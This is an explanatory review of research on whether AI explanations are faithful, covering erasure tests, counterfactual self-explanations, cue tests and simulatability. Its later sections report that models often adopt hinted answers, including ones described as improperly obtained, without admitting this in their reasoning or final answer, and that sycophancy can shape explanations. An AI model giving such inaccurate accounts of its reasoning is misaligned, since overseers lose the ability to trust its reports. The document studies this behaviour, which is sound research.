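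The experiments used two sizes of RoBERTa, a masked language model, with 125 million and 355 million weights. The 16 classification datasets covered tasks including sentiment, paraphrase, medical diagnosis and question answering. The table gives ACU, in percentage points, for the smaller model on SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, and bAbI-2, a set of artificial stories with questions. Gradient methods rely on small changes to each word, while leave-one-out masks one word at a time. "Signed" methods distinguish words that support an answer from those that count against it, while "absolute" methods rank both kinds by strength alone.

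| Method | SST2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (signed) | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Leave-one-out (signed) | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients (signed) | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Leave-one-out (absolute) | 16.6 | 28.5 |
| Integrated gradients (absolute) | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Gradient (absolute) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Input times gradient (absolute) | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Input times gradient (signed) | −3.7 | 19.7 |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the methods based on masking are consistently the most faithful. On these two datasets, though, whether a method is signed or absolute matters more than whether it uses masking. Absolute leave-one-out is only three points ahead of absolute integrated gradients on SST2 and slightly behind it on bAbI-2. Signed methods have an advantage because they can mask "superb" early and leave "drags" until last, so the remaining words suggest the wrong answer. The beam search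 score on SST2 implies an average accuracy of roughly 25%, when guessing would give about 50%. Madsen and colleagues leave readers to decide whether comparing signed and absolute methods is fair.

They also claim that masked fine-tuning makes the explanations themselves more faithful. This is hard to test, because the score is invalid for a model without that training. The nearest comparison is with an earlier study that retrained RoBERTa after each round of masking. With masked fine-tuning, plain gradient explanations got 40.4% of the best possible score for an absolute method on SST2, compared with 26.1% with retraining. But if the retrained models could infer some labels from the masks, their accuracy would have fallen less and the explanations would have looked worse than they were. The improvement could therefore come from better measurement rather than better explanations.

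### What changes when the explanation comes last

L2X and similar methods train on an approximate faithfulness score, so the selector can exploit any flaw in the score, for instance by encoding the answer in which words it selects. Masked fine-tuning only tries to make the score valid. It uses no explanations during training, and developers look for one afterward. They can compare several explanation methods on the same model, and a bad explanation gets a low score without having influenced what the model learned.

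Models with masked fine-tuning, however, lack the guarantee that comes with a selector, which passes only the marked words to the predictor. A RoBERTa classifier trained this way still receives the whole review, and nothing ensures that any short list of words accounts for its answer. Madsen and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee that a faithful explanation exists.

Beam search also brings back some of the pressure to optimize for the score that training avoided. It maximizes the score directly, so its first place in the table is mostly evidence that the search works. It shows that the explanations are the most faithful only if the erasure test measures faithfulness correctly. In their position paper, Madsen and colleagues worry more about the search itself, because an explanation made of separate words cannot be improved by the small, smooth adjustments used to train neural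 networks.

### How serious the problem is for text

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) propose a more cautious test in *F-Fidelity*. They fine-tune a copy of the model on texts with up to 10% of the words missing. To evaluate an explanation, they remove a random half of the words it marks, but never more than 10% of the text, and average the results over 50 random draws. The cap keeps the test inputs similar to the training inputs. It also makes the test unsuitable for very short texts, since 10% of the eight-word film review is less than one word.

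To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took reasonable explanations and replaced increasing shares of them with noise, which gave a known ranking from best to worst. For one image explanation method, the ordinary erasure test ranked the explanations almost backwards, while F-Fidelity mostly recovered the right order. On SST2 and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the ordinary test did nearly as well as F-Fidelity. Masking a tenth of the input lowered an image classifier's accuracy from 73.2% to 41.8%, but lowered a transformer's accuracy on SST2 only from 80.9% to 73.3%. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend simpler tests for many language tasks.

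That recommendation seems reasonable for ranking explanation methods over a whole dataset, but less so for explaining a single decision. The ranking exercise was fairly easy because the noise levels were 20 percentage points apart, and a test can get the average order right while being wrong about the word "superb" in one review. F-Fidelity also shares ROAR's weakness of scoring a fine-tuned copy instead of the model in use. In an image experiment, heavier masking during fine-tuning made the copy agree with the original less often.

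### Models that generate text

Chatbots predict the next word and don't normally learn to fill in blanks, so masked fine-tuning doesn't transfer to them directly. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding mask tokens to the input during training while leaving the prediction task unchanged, or telling a chatbot that a marker stands for redacted text. Vafa and colleagues had already used a similar idea in 2021 with GPT-2, an early generative model, to find small sets of words that explain each prediction.

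The problem can be severe in generative models. In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) counted an altered SST2 sentence as unfamiliar if it was less probable than 99% of the original sentences. For a version of Google's Gemma-2b trained to follow instructions, 93% to 99% of sentences with masked words were unfamiliar. When the words were deleted instead, 20% to 81% were unfamiliar, depending on which importance method chose the words. But for a version fine-tuned on the task without using masking in training, the figure never exceeded 2.3%. This seems to conflict with the RoBERTa results, though that study measured familiarity by the model's internal activations rather than the probability of the text.

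Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh change the test instead of the model. They mask the 10% of words that an explanation ranks highest and have a second language model fill the gaps with words meant to change the answer. If the answer stays the same, they mask another 10%, up to half the text. An explanation scores better when fewer words have to be replaced to change the answer. In the film review, the second model might replace "superb" with "wooden", which leaves a normal sentence without a blank.

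With one of these editing models and the fine-tuned Gemma, a simple gradient method needed to mask 33.5% of the words on SST2, leave-one-out erasure 35.5%, and random selection 44.6%. Integrated gradients did no better than chance at 45.7%, although its signed version scored well with RoBERTa on the same dataset. On a set of news articles, most methods beat random selection, but by no more than two percentage points. Replacing "superb" with "wooden" both removes praise and adds criticism, so a changed answer doesn't show how much "superb" contributed on its own. A poor result may also mean that the editing model chose bad replacements.

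Erasure tests are still used for generative models. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) applies several to six models and notes that many implementations replace words with a neutral mask token because deleting them can make the input unfamiliar to the model. With the instruction-following Gemma, however, mask tokens caused more unfamiliar inputs than deletion did. Erasure tests can also compare importance methods unfairly. Some methods concentrate their scores on a few words and others spread them widely, so a test that removes text in proportion to the scores can remove much more information for one method than for another. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts for the expected information loss before comparing methods.

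All these tests evaluate explanations that assign importance to parts of the input. If a review calls a film "not bad", such an explanation can mark both words as important, but it cannot show that "not" reverses the meaning of "bad".

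## Asking a model to explain itself

A chatbot can explain in prose how words such as "not" and "bad" work together, and it can also explain itself in more rigid formats. If a chatbot has labeled "The plot drags but the acting is superb" as positive, its self-explanation could take any of these forms:

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| List of important words | "superb" |
| Redacted input | "The plot drags but the acting is REDACTED" |
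| Counterfactual input | "The plot drags and the acting is wooden" |
| Free text after the answer | "Positive. The reviewer dislikes the pacing but admires the acting." |
| Chain of thought before the answer | "'Drags' is a mild complaint and 'superb' is strong praise, so the answer is positive." |

The word list and the redacted review both imply that the chatbot could not have judged the review without "superb". The counterfactual implies that it would have answered "negative" if the acting had been wooden. Anyone with access to the chatbot can check these claims by submitting the edited reviews. The free-text explanation is harder to check because it mentions both the pacing and the acting but doesn't imply how the chatbot would judge any other review.

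The last two forms could contain the same sentences, but their order matters because a chatbot writes one word or part of a word at a time, each based on all the text so far. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore help cause it. An explanation written afterward is too late to affect the answer, although it may accurately describe how the chatbot reached it.

A model's reasoning may have no effect on its answer, even when it could have. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested this by putting mistakes into a model's reasoning, such as changing "2 + 3 = 5" to "2 + 3 = 6", and checking whether the final answer changed to match. In a 2024 paper on self-explanations, Madsen and colleagues doubt that this test is completely valid. A model might treat the false sum as a typo and ignore it, even if it normally relies on its reasoning.

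### Reasons to expect faithfulness, and reasons not to

Before chatbots, researchers often used a separate model to write counterfactuals. They might train it on explanations written by people and use the classifier only to filter the results. Madsen and colleagues see little reason to think that such edits represent the classifier. When a chatbot both classifies and edits the review, the same weights produce the "positive" label and the edit, so in principle the chatbot could use or simulate its own classification to work out what would change the label.

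There is some evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings when they explain themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than explanations written by models from other families, even stronger ones. But researchers disagree about how to interpret such results. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) argues that models trained to describe their own internal states have an advantage at that task simply because they already work in their own representational space. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) asks for evidence from inside the network that the decision and the self-report share computation. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks but neither universal nor reliable. Unreliable access is a problem even for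 someone who only wants to know why a chatbot liked a review and doesn't care whether its explanation counts as introspection, because they can't tell from the text which explanations drew on that access.

The argument against expecting faithful explanations is that ordinary training makes them convincing without tying them to the model's workings. Herrewijnen and colleagues also blame sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to agree with and flatter users, so a user who seems to care about acting may get an explanation about acting. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing in standard training encourages faithfulness. Models first learn to predict text about the outside world, and later training doesn't reward them for predicting how they would answer in a separate conversation.

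These arguments are compatible, because shared weights can make faithful explanations possible even if ordinary training does little to produce them. Madsen and colleagues also describe how a chatbot could explain itself correctly without any self-knowledge. If it classifies and edits film reviews much as people do, its edits will usually change its answer. Its explanations would then be correct only because it judges film reviews correctly.

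### The self-consistency check

Madsen and colleagues designed a test for the first three forms in the table. For the film review, it works as follows:

1. The researcher asks the chatbot for the sentiment of the review. The chatbot may answer "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown", and the prompt mentions that the text can contain redacted words.
2. The researcher asks for an explanation. For a counterfactual, the chatbot must make the review negative with as few edits as possible. For a word list, it must name the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined". For a redaction, it must blank out those words itself.
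3. If the explanation is a word list, a program replaces the listed words with a redaction marker.
4. The researcher opens a new session and repeats the question from step 1 with the edited review.
5. A counterfactual passes if the answer is now "negative". A word list or redaction passes if the chatbot can no longer classify the review and answers "unknown".

The score is the share of explanations that pass. Madsen and colleagues count only texts that the chatbot classified correctly in step 1, because if the chatbot had mistakenly called the film review negative, a "counterfactual" that changed nothing would pass.

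The "unknown" option avoids a problem that Huang and colleagues had in 2023 when they tried to run an erasure test on ChatGPT by asking it to state its confidence as a number. The numbers were badly calibrated, and ChatGPT tended not to choose a sentiment when information was missing.

The new session in step 4 is necessary because the instruction to make the review negative is still in the old one, and might by itself cause the chatbot to answer "negative". Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, measured how much this matters. One of their tasks was to rewrite grade-school math problems so that the answer became a given number. In one example, the original answer was 16 and the target was 25. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters changed a starting weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. In a new session, the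 model answered the rewritten problem with 26.

A Mistral model with 24 billion weights got the target number on 0% of the rewritten problems in a new session, but on 86% when the earlier conversation was still in its context. For Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion weights, the figure rose from 6% to 85%. The models were most likely copying the target. But on a set of yes-or-no decisions about loans, medical treatment and similar matters, keeping the earlier conversation lowered the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 90% to 77%.

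A correct explanation can fail the test for word lists and redactions. Suppose "superb" decided the answer, and the chatbot lists only that word. The review in step 4 is then "The plot drags but the acting is REDACTED", and the chatbot could reasonably answer "negative" because of "drags", so the explanation would fail. To pass, the chatbot has to list every word that hints at any sentiment, which isn't what most users mean when they ask why. It could also pass by redacting the whole review, although Madsen and colleagues did not observe this in practice.

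In the check, the most faithful form of explanation differed between models and between tasks. On film reviews, it was the counterfactual for Meta's Llama 2, the word list for Mistral and the redaction for the larger version of Falcon. The larger Llama 2 did well with counterfactuals only on film reviews, and with word lists only on two other tasks: judging whether one text follows from another and answering questions about simple artificial stories. These models are now several generations old, so the ranking is mainly of historical interest. The forms also weren't tested on equal terms, because a counterfactual has to produce the opposite answer and the other forms have to produce "unknown".

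The larger Llama 2 scored about the same whether the prompts asked how "you" or "a human" would classify the text. If the chatbot had been using knowledge of itself, "you" might have helped. In the worked examples, the request for an explanation also came in a separate session, so the chatbot edited the review with no record of the answer it was supposed to explain.

### Larger models flip their answers more often

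More recent models often pass the counterfactual version of the check, provided they are big enough. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on an entailment task, which asks whether a statement follows from a text. They measured the flip rate, meaning how often a model's edit changed its own answer. These are some of the results with their basic prompt:

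| Model (billions of weights) | Film reviews | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (1) | 3% | 22% |
| Llama (8) | 80% | 65% |
| Llama (70) | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen (1.5) | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen (7) | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen (72) | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, the rank correlation between model size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would mean that a larger model always had a higher rate. The flip rate rose by an average of about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, but the increase flattened considerably at larger sizes. On film reviews, Llama's rate rose by 77 points between 1 and 8 billion weights, but by only about 2 more between 8 and 70 billion.

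Dehghanighobadi and colleagues state the opposite, that smaller models tend to produce valid counterfactuals more often, but their results don't support this very well. With their basic prompt, the larger Llama beat the smaller one on all six datasets, and the comparisons within the Mistral and Gemma families were mixed.

Keeping the prediction and the edit in one conversation seems to help a little. Kalyvas and colleagues found an average flip rate of 65% this way, compared with 62% for the basic prompt, which gives the model its first answer but not the earlier conversation. The edited text still needs to be tested in a new session, as they did.

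They conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions, partly because larger models made more of their edits in passages that people had marked as evidence (a correlation of 0.78). But overlap with human annotations is a sign of plausibility, not faithfulness. A large model has learned what negative reviews sound like and probably labels reviews much as people do, so it could edit the passages people marked and change its own prediction without any self-knowledge.

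Another of their prompts told the model to name the words that caused its answer and then change only those. Of the three prompts, this one produced the edits closest to the original text in 15 of 20 settings, and the edits that best matched human annotations also in 15 of 20. Its flip rate was higher than the basic prompt's in 11 of the 20 settings, so Kalyvas and colleagues' statement that it made the explanations less faithful is too strong as a comparison with that prompt. But the flip rate was lower for every Qwen model with at least 14 billion weights, so for those models the more convincing edits were less faithful.

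### Why flipping the answer is easy

A counterfactual explanation is supposed to be the smallest change that works. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer to the input $x$, and $d$ measures the distance between two inputs, the ideal counterfactual is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x).$$

The flip test checks only the condition on the right. "A dreadful film with no plot" would pass for the running example, but it doesn't indicate that "superb" mattered. Madsen and colleagues report a real case in which Llama 2 was asked to make as few edits as possible to a scathing review of a film about the outlaw Ned Kelly. It produced a longer paragraph of praise, with a new passage about the captivating wild west atmosphere, and the flip test scored this as faithful.

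Kalyvas and colleagues found that the largest Qwen model changed about 22% of the text when it edited film reviews. They don't claim that their models found the smallest edits. Nobody can search every possible rewording of a review, so we don't know whether changing 5% would have been enough.

Mayne and colleagues solved this problem by replacing free text with small tables of data. In one task, the model receives a person's age (17 to 96) and education (24 levels) and predicts whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year. There are only 1,920 combinations, so the researchers asked the model about every one of them. They could then look up whether a proposed edit would change the answer, and find the smallest edit that would. They measured distance by

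$$d(z,z')=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\frac{|z_k-z'_k|}{\max(z_k)-\min(z_k)},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the original and edited entries and $p$ is the number of features.

For example, a model might predict an income below $50,000 for a 30-year-old and switch to "above" at 34. The smallest edit that changes the prediction adds four years, a distance of (4/79)/2, or about 0.03. If the model says "I would have answered 'above' if this person were 50", the explanation is true but overshoots the smallest edit by about 0.10. If it says 32 instead, the explanation is false, because the model would still predict "below" at that age.

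The study tested seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The researchers first asked the models for any edit that would change the answer, then separately asked for the smallest such edit. The first two columns of figures are averages over the seven models.

| Task | Free edits that changed the answer | "Smallest" edits that changed the answer | Average overshoot of o3's free edits |
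|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 97% | 36% | 0.16 |
| House prices | 96% | 20% | 0.42 |
| Heart disease | 98% | 27% | 0.50 |

An overshoot of 1 would span the entire dataset, so o3's free edits went far beyond what was necessary. When it had to raise a house's predicted price above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, which had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. That edit certainly changes the model's answer, but readers can learn almost nothing from it about the point at which the answer changes. When the models tried to make the smallest edit, their changes were usually too small to change the answer. They found the exact smallest edit in 14.9% of cases, up from 2.9% with free edits.

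Mayne and colleagues then looked for the cause of the failures. Inconsistent answers don't seem to be responsible. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the edits that had originally failed also failed with every rewording. Arithmetic isn't the main cause either, because o3 correctly picked the closest of four options in all 1,000 trials of a separate test.

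The most suggestive evidence is that, in 30 examples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model with 70 billion weights never explicitly tried to predict its own answer and often wrote as if another model would make the decision. Relying on this evidence assumes that the written reasoning reflects what the model was doing, which is open to dispute. Telling the model to predict its own answers step by step barely helped, raising the success rate on house prices from 21.4% to 23.3%.

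Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its performance on this task. This makes the correlation of 0.87 less impressive, since larger models may just be better at writing text that plainly reverses the sentiment of a review. But the comparison is loose, because their smallest model, with 27 billion weights, is larger than most of those in the 2026 study, and predicting incomes from a table is unlike judging a film review. All seven of their models also date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

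### Do current tests suit self-explanations?

In their July 2026 opinion paper, Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the usual faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations, because a model's answers can vary for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The studies above allow a partial check of this argument.

One objection is that a model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run proves little. This is a fair criticism of Madsen and colleagues, who ran each prompt once. But Mayne and colleagues repeated their experiment with more randomness in the models' outputs and got similar results. They did find that Llama's answers were unstable in a narrow region around the line between "above" and "below", where a good minimal edit should land. Repeated runs therefore matter more for judging a single explanation than for comparing models.

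The objection that results depend on trivial changes in the prompt is weaker, because rewording the prompts did not improve the explanations much in these studies. In the 2024 study, the larger Llama 2 scored about the same with every prompt variant, and none of 20 rewordings by Mayne and colleagues got Llama 3.3 70B to produce edits that were both small and successful. Larger changes to the procedure do have an effect. When Dehghanighobadi and colleagues had the same Llama model name the decisive words before editing them, its success rate on the yes-or-no decisions fell from 90% to 47%.

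The objection to altered inputs is more serious. A model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge, refuse to answer because the text looks strange, or respond to hidden patterns in text that it wrote itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) strengthens the objection, since it found that the measured benefit of explanations depended on how the researchers constructed the altered questions. The objection clearly applies to redacted reviews and to reviews that a chatbot has rewritten, but mostly not to the tables of Mayne and colleagues. Every edited entry in those tables is an ordinary combination of values in the same template as the original. The models were not ignoring the input, because when they could edit it freely, their edits nearly always changed the answer. Their attempts to find the smallest edit that would change the answer still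 failed most of the time.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt self-explanations because asking for one may change the decision. This concern applies to a chain of thought, which comes before the answer, but not to the self-consistency check, where the researcher asks for an explanation after the chatbot has answered.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose also judging self-explanations by their actionability, meaning whether they help people make informed decisions and act on them. A chatbot might give a doctor arguments for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to her. She can assess those arguments on their medical merits, even if they didn't influence the chatbot's own answer. An auditor who wants to know why a model rejected a loan application can't assess an explanation this way, because the question is about the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that "an unfaithful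 explanation cannot be safely acted upon", so the auditor still needs some test of faithfulness.

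## How well untrained self-explanations predict a model's behavior

An auditor can judge a self-explanation more easily if she already knows part of what caused the answer. In a cue test, researchers supply a known cause by adding a hint to the prompt, then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced the test in 2023 and found that models often adopted an answer suggested by a supposed expert without mentioning the expert in their chain of thought.

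Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, set out the usual procedure:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question. Suppose it picks B.
2. The researcher picks one of the other options at random, say D, and asks the question again with a cue in front, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D".
3. If the model doesn't switch to D, the researcher drops the question, because the cue had no visible effect.
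4. If the model does switch, another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it mentions the professor's opinion.

The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue. In this test the researcher, not the model as in the self-consistency check, chooses how to edit the input, and doesn't tell the model which part of the prompt is under test.

### What models admit

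The best-known results come from a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen, Benton and colleagues. They tested two reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before answering. They used six kinds of cue, including answers hidden in metadata and answers that the prompt described as improperly obtained. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cues that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

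These rates depend a lot on the setup. Chua and Evans reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary, non-reasoning model. Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with the six kinds of cue from the Anthropic study and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rate was 53.9% when models followed an expert or a user, but only 35.5% when they followed an earlier answer. The rates also depend on how responses are classified. Three automated methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart for the same 10,276 responses.

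The content of a hint also affects how often models mention it. In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mentioned hints far more often when the hint was an equation than when it was a bare answer. A plausible reason is that a model has to write an equation into its working to use it, but can adopt a bare answer without mentioning the hint.

Most users never read the chain of thought, so it also matters whether the final answer mentions what influenced it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, took 10,506 responses in which a model had chosen the wrong option suggested by a cue, and searched the reasoning and the visible answer for words connected with the cue.

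| Where the cue words appeared | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the reasoning contained cue words in 93% of cases and the visible answer in none.

The gap between reasoning and answer is probably real, but the exact figures are unreliable. The search terms included "pattern", "source" and "consistent", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to a cue, especially when it runs to thousands of words. Young also counted every response that matched the cue's wrong answer, even though some models would presumably have chosen that answer without the cue.

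### Is leaving out a cue unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava object that a chain of thought can leave something out and still be accurate in what it includes. A model's computation is spread over many parts of the network, so any prose account of it must be selective. They reproduced the standard result with three small models, which failed to mention the cue in at least 80% of the cases where they switched answers. They then applied other tests to the same chains of thought.

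In one of these tests, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. The answer changed, showing that the reasoning had mattered, in more than 20% of cases in many settings and in 60% in the most favorable one. They also traced how the cue affected the answer and found that reasoning can pass on part of a cue's effect without ever mentioning the cue. For example, a professor's preference for D might lead the model to think of arguments for D, which might then lead it to answer D.

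They also sampled many responses to each question to see whether the model would eventually mention the cue. With the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was close to 90% for a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights, but below 50% for the other two models. With metadata or visual markers as the cue, sampling more responses barely raised the chance of a mention.

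The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds because a user normally gets only one response. If each response had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 responses would include at least one mention about 89% of the time. Lack of space doesn't seem to be the whole problem either, since Young notes that in the Anthropic study, the chains of thought that omitted the cue were longer than those that included it.

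Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't prove the rest of the explanation false. But if the auditor wants to know whether the professor's opinion changed the answer, arguments for D that never mention the professor will mislead her, even if those arguments helped produce the answer.

### Why cue tests lose their signal

A cue test can only score explanations on questions where the model follows the cue. Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 questions and the model switches to the cued answer on 300 of them. If half of those explanations mention the cue, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If a newer model switches on only ten questions, the margin is about 31 points, and a model that never switches gets no score. The researcher can then tell that the newer model is harder to mislead, but not whether its explanations are better.

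*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, calls this the vanishing signal problem. Tests for mistakes in a model's reasoning have the same problem, because better models make fewer mistakes. The paper quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness."

The open-weight models in Young's study still followed cues often enough to test, even allowing for some answers that would have been wrong anyway. The 10,506 responses were about 30% of all responses to prompts with cues, and the models included several from late 2025 and early 2026. Too little cue-following is a bigger problem with the strongest proprietary models, which auditors will most want to test.

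### Measuring what an explanation adds

Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from a different idea, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. Suppose a model decides that a 45-year-old patient doesn't have heart disease, and its explanation stresses the patient's age. Reading that explanation should help an observer guess what the model will decide about a 62-year-old with the same test results. The test doesn't require tricking the model, so it still works on a model that ignores cues.

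The observer is a simulator, a second language model. It receives the original input, the first model's answer and a counterfactual input, and predicts the first model's answer to the counterfactual. It then makes the prediction again with the explanation in view. The rise in accuracy is the simulatability gain. Because there is less room for improvement when the simulator already does well, the researchers divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

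$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{with}}$ and $A_{\text{without}}$ are the simulator's accuracy with and without the explanation, and NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the simulator's errors. An NSG of 1 would mean perfect prediction, zero means the explanations didn't help, and a negative value means they made the predictions worse.

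The choice of counterfactuals matters a great deal. If they are too different from the original, the simulator has to guess what the model knows in general instead of applying the model's stated reasons. Earlier researchers inserted random words or had a language model edit the input, which could produce implausible patients or employees, such as an executive on an entry-level salary. The 2026 study mostly avoids this by using real entries from public datasets. For each patient, for example, the researchers found others in the same dataset who differed in at most two features.

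They used six datasets of this kind, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, employees leaving their jobs and a bank's marketing campaign. The seventh consisted of computer-generated moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. They drew 1,000 pairs of questions from each, or 7,000 in all, and tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, with five models acting as simulators. (Four of the five were also among the 18, but this seems to have had little effect on the results.)

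### The results

Every model's explanations helped the simulators predict its behavior. The NSG ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-weight Gemma, corresponding to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The last column of the table gives the share of explanations for which all five simulators predicted wrongly.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five simulators wrong |
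|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Greater capability didn't help much beyond a certain point. NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen family but showed no such trend among the proprietary models. More reasoning time made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 and helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 only slightly. For the Qwen models, the short explanation written for the user was more useful than the raw chain of thought, which was more than five times as long on average. The relevant reasons may just have been harder to find in the chain of thought, so this result doesn't mean that it was less accurate.

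Part of the gain comes from correcting a bias in the simulators, which tend to predict that a small difference between two patients will change the model's answer. Without explanations, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the model had given the same answer twice. With explanations, this fell to 18.2%. The researchers count this in favor of the explanations, and they may be right. But an explanation could also correct this bias just by making the original answer sound well supported, whether or not it gave the real reasons.

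The better simulators showed less of this tendency and also gained less. Gemini 3 Flash rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, while Qwen 3 32B rose from 65.0% to 76.9%. Normalizing doesn't remove the difference, as the NSGs are about 23% and 34%, respectively. NSG therefore depends partly on the simulators, so scores from studies that use different simulators aren't comparable.

Scores differed more between datasets than between most models. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. On the dilemmas, every Gemma model had a negative score, and the 12-billion-weight version scored −30.4%, so an observer would have predicted its behavior better without its explanations. In a smaller experiment with questions about social stereotypes, Qwen 3 32B scored 9.4% and Gemma 3 27B scored 2.9%. Explanations may be less faithful when the subject is morally sensitive, but these datasets also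 differ in many other ways.

No explanation could bring the NSG to 100%, because models are inconsistent. If a model calls the same patient healthy in eight runs out of ten, the best possible prediction is "healthy", and it will be wrong a fifth of the time. The researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of a simulator that always predicted the model's most common answer. This ceiling was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual scores were about 46% and 38% of those ceilings, so inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

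Ordinary training may make a model's explanations more faithful. The developers of Olmo 3, an open model, published copies of it from successive stages of training. NSG stayed flat or fell while the model was learning to predict text, then generally rose during the later training that turned it into an assistant, although no stage was meant to reward faithful explanations. This evidence comes from only one family of models.

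### Explanations that mislead every simulator

The paper calls an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators predict wrongly after reading it. Between 5% and 15% of explanations met this definition, and the smallest models did worst. "Misleading" is a little strong, because the definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right beforehand, so some of these explanations may merely have failed to correct a mistake.

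In one case, GPT-5.2's explanation failed to predict its behavior. A self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The two groups have the same professions. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. But when the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

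The men die in both versions, but following the principle in the explanation would have saved them in the second. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation and made the same switch. Each model answered each version only once, so the switches could be partly due to chance, but it is striking that both were in the same direction.

On average, the results don't suggest that models mainly hide their social biases. In the income dataset, explanations were no more likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't. Differences in features such as education and occupation did make highly misleading explanations more likely. For breast cancer, changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy made them 1.83 times as common. Models often seem to have difficulty describing how they use legitimate information.

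### Swapping explanations between models

To test whether any sensible explanation would help a simulator, regardless of which model wrote it, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. They used the top three models from each family and excluded simulators related to the model that wrote the explanation.

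| Family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's explanation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
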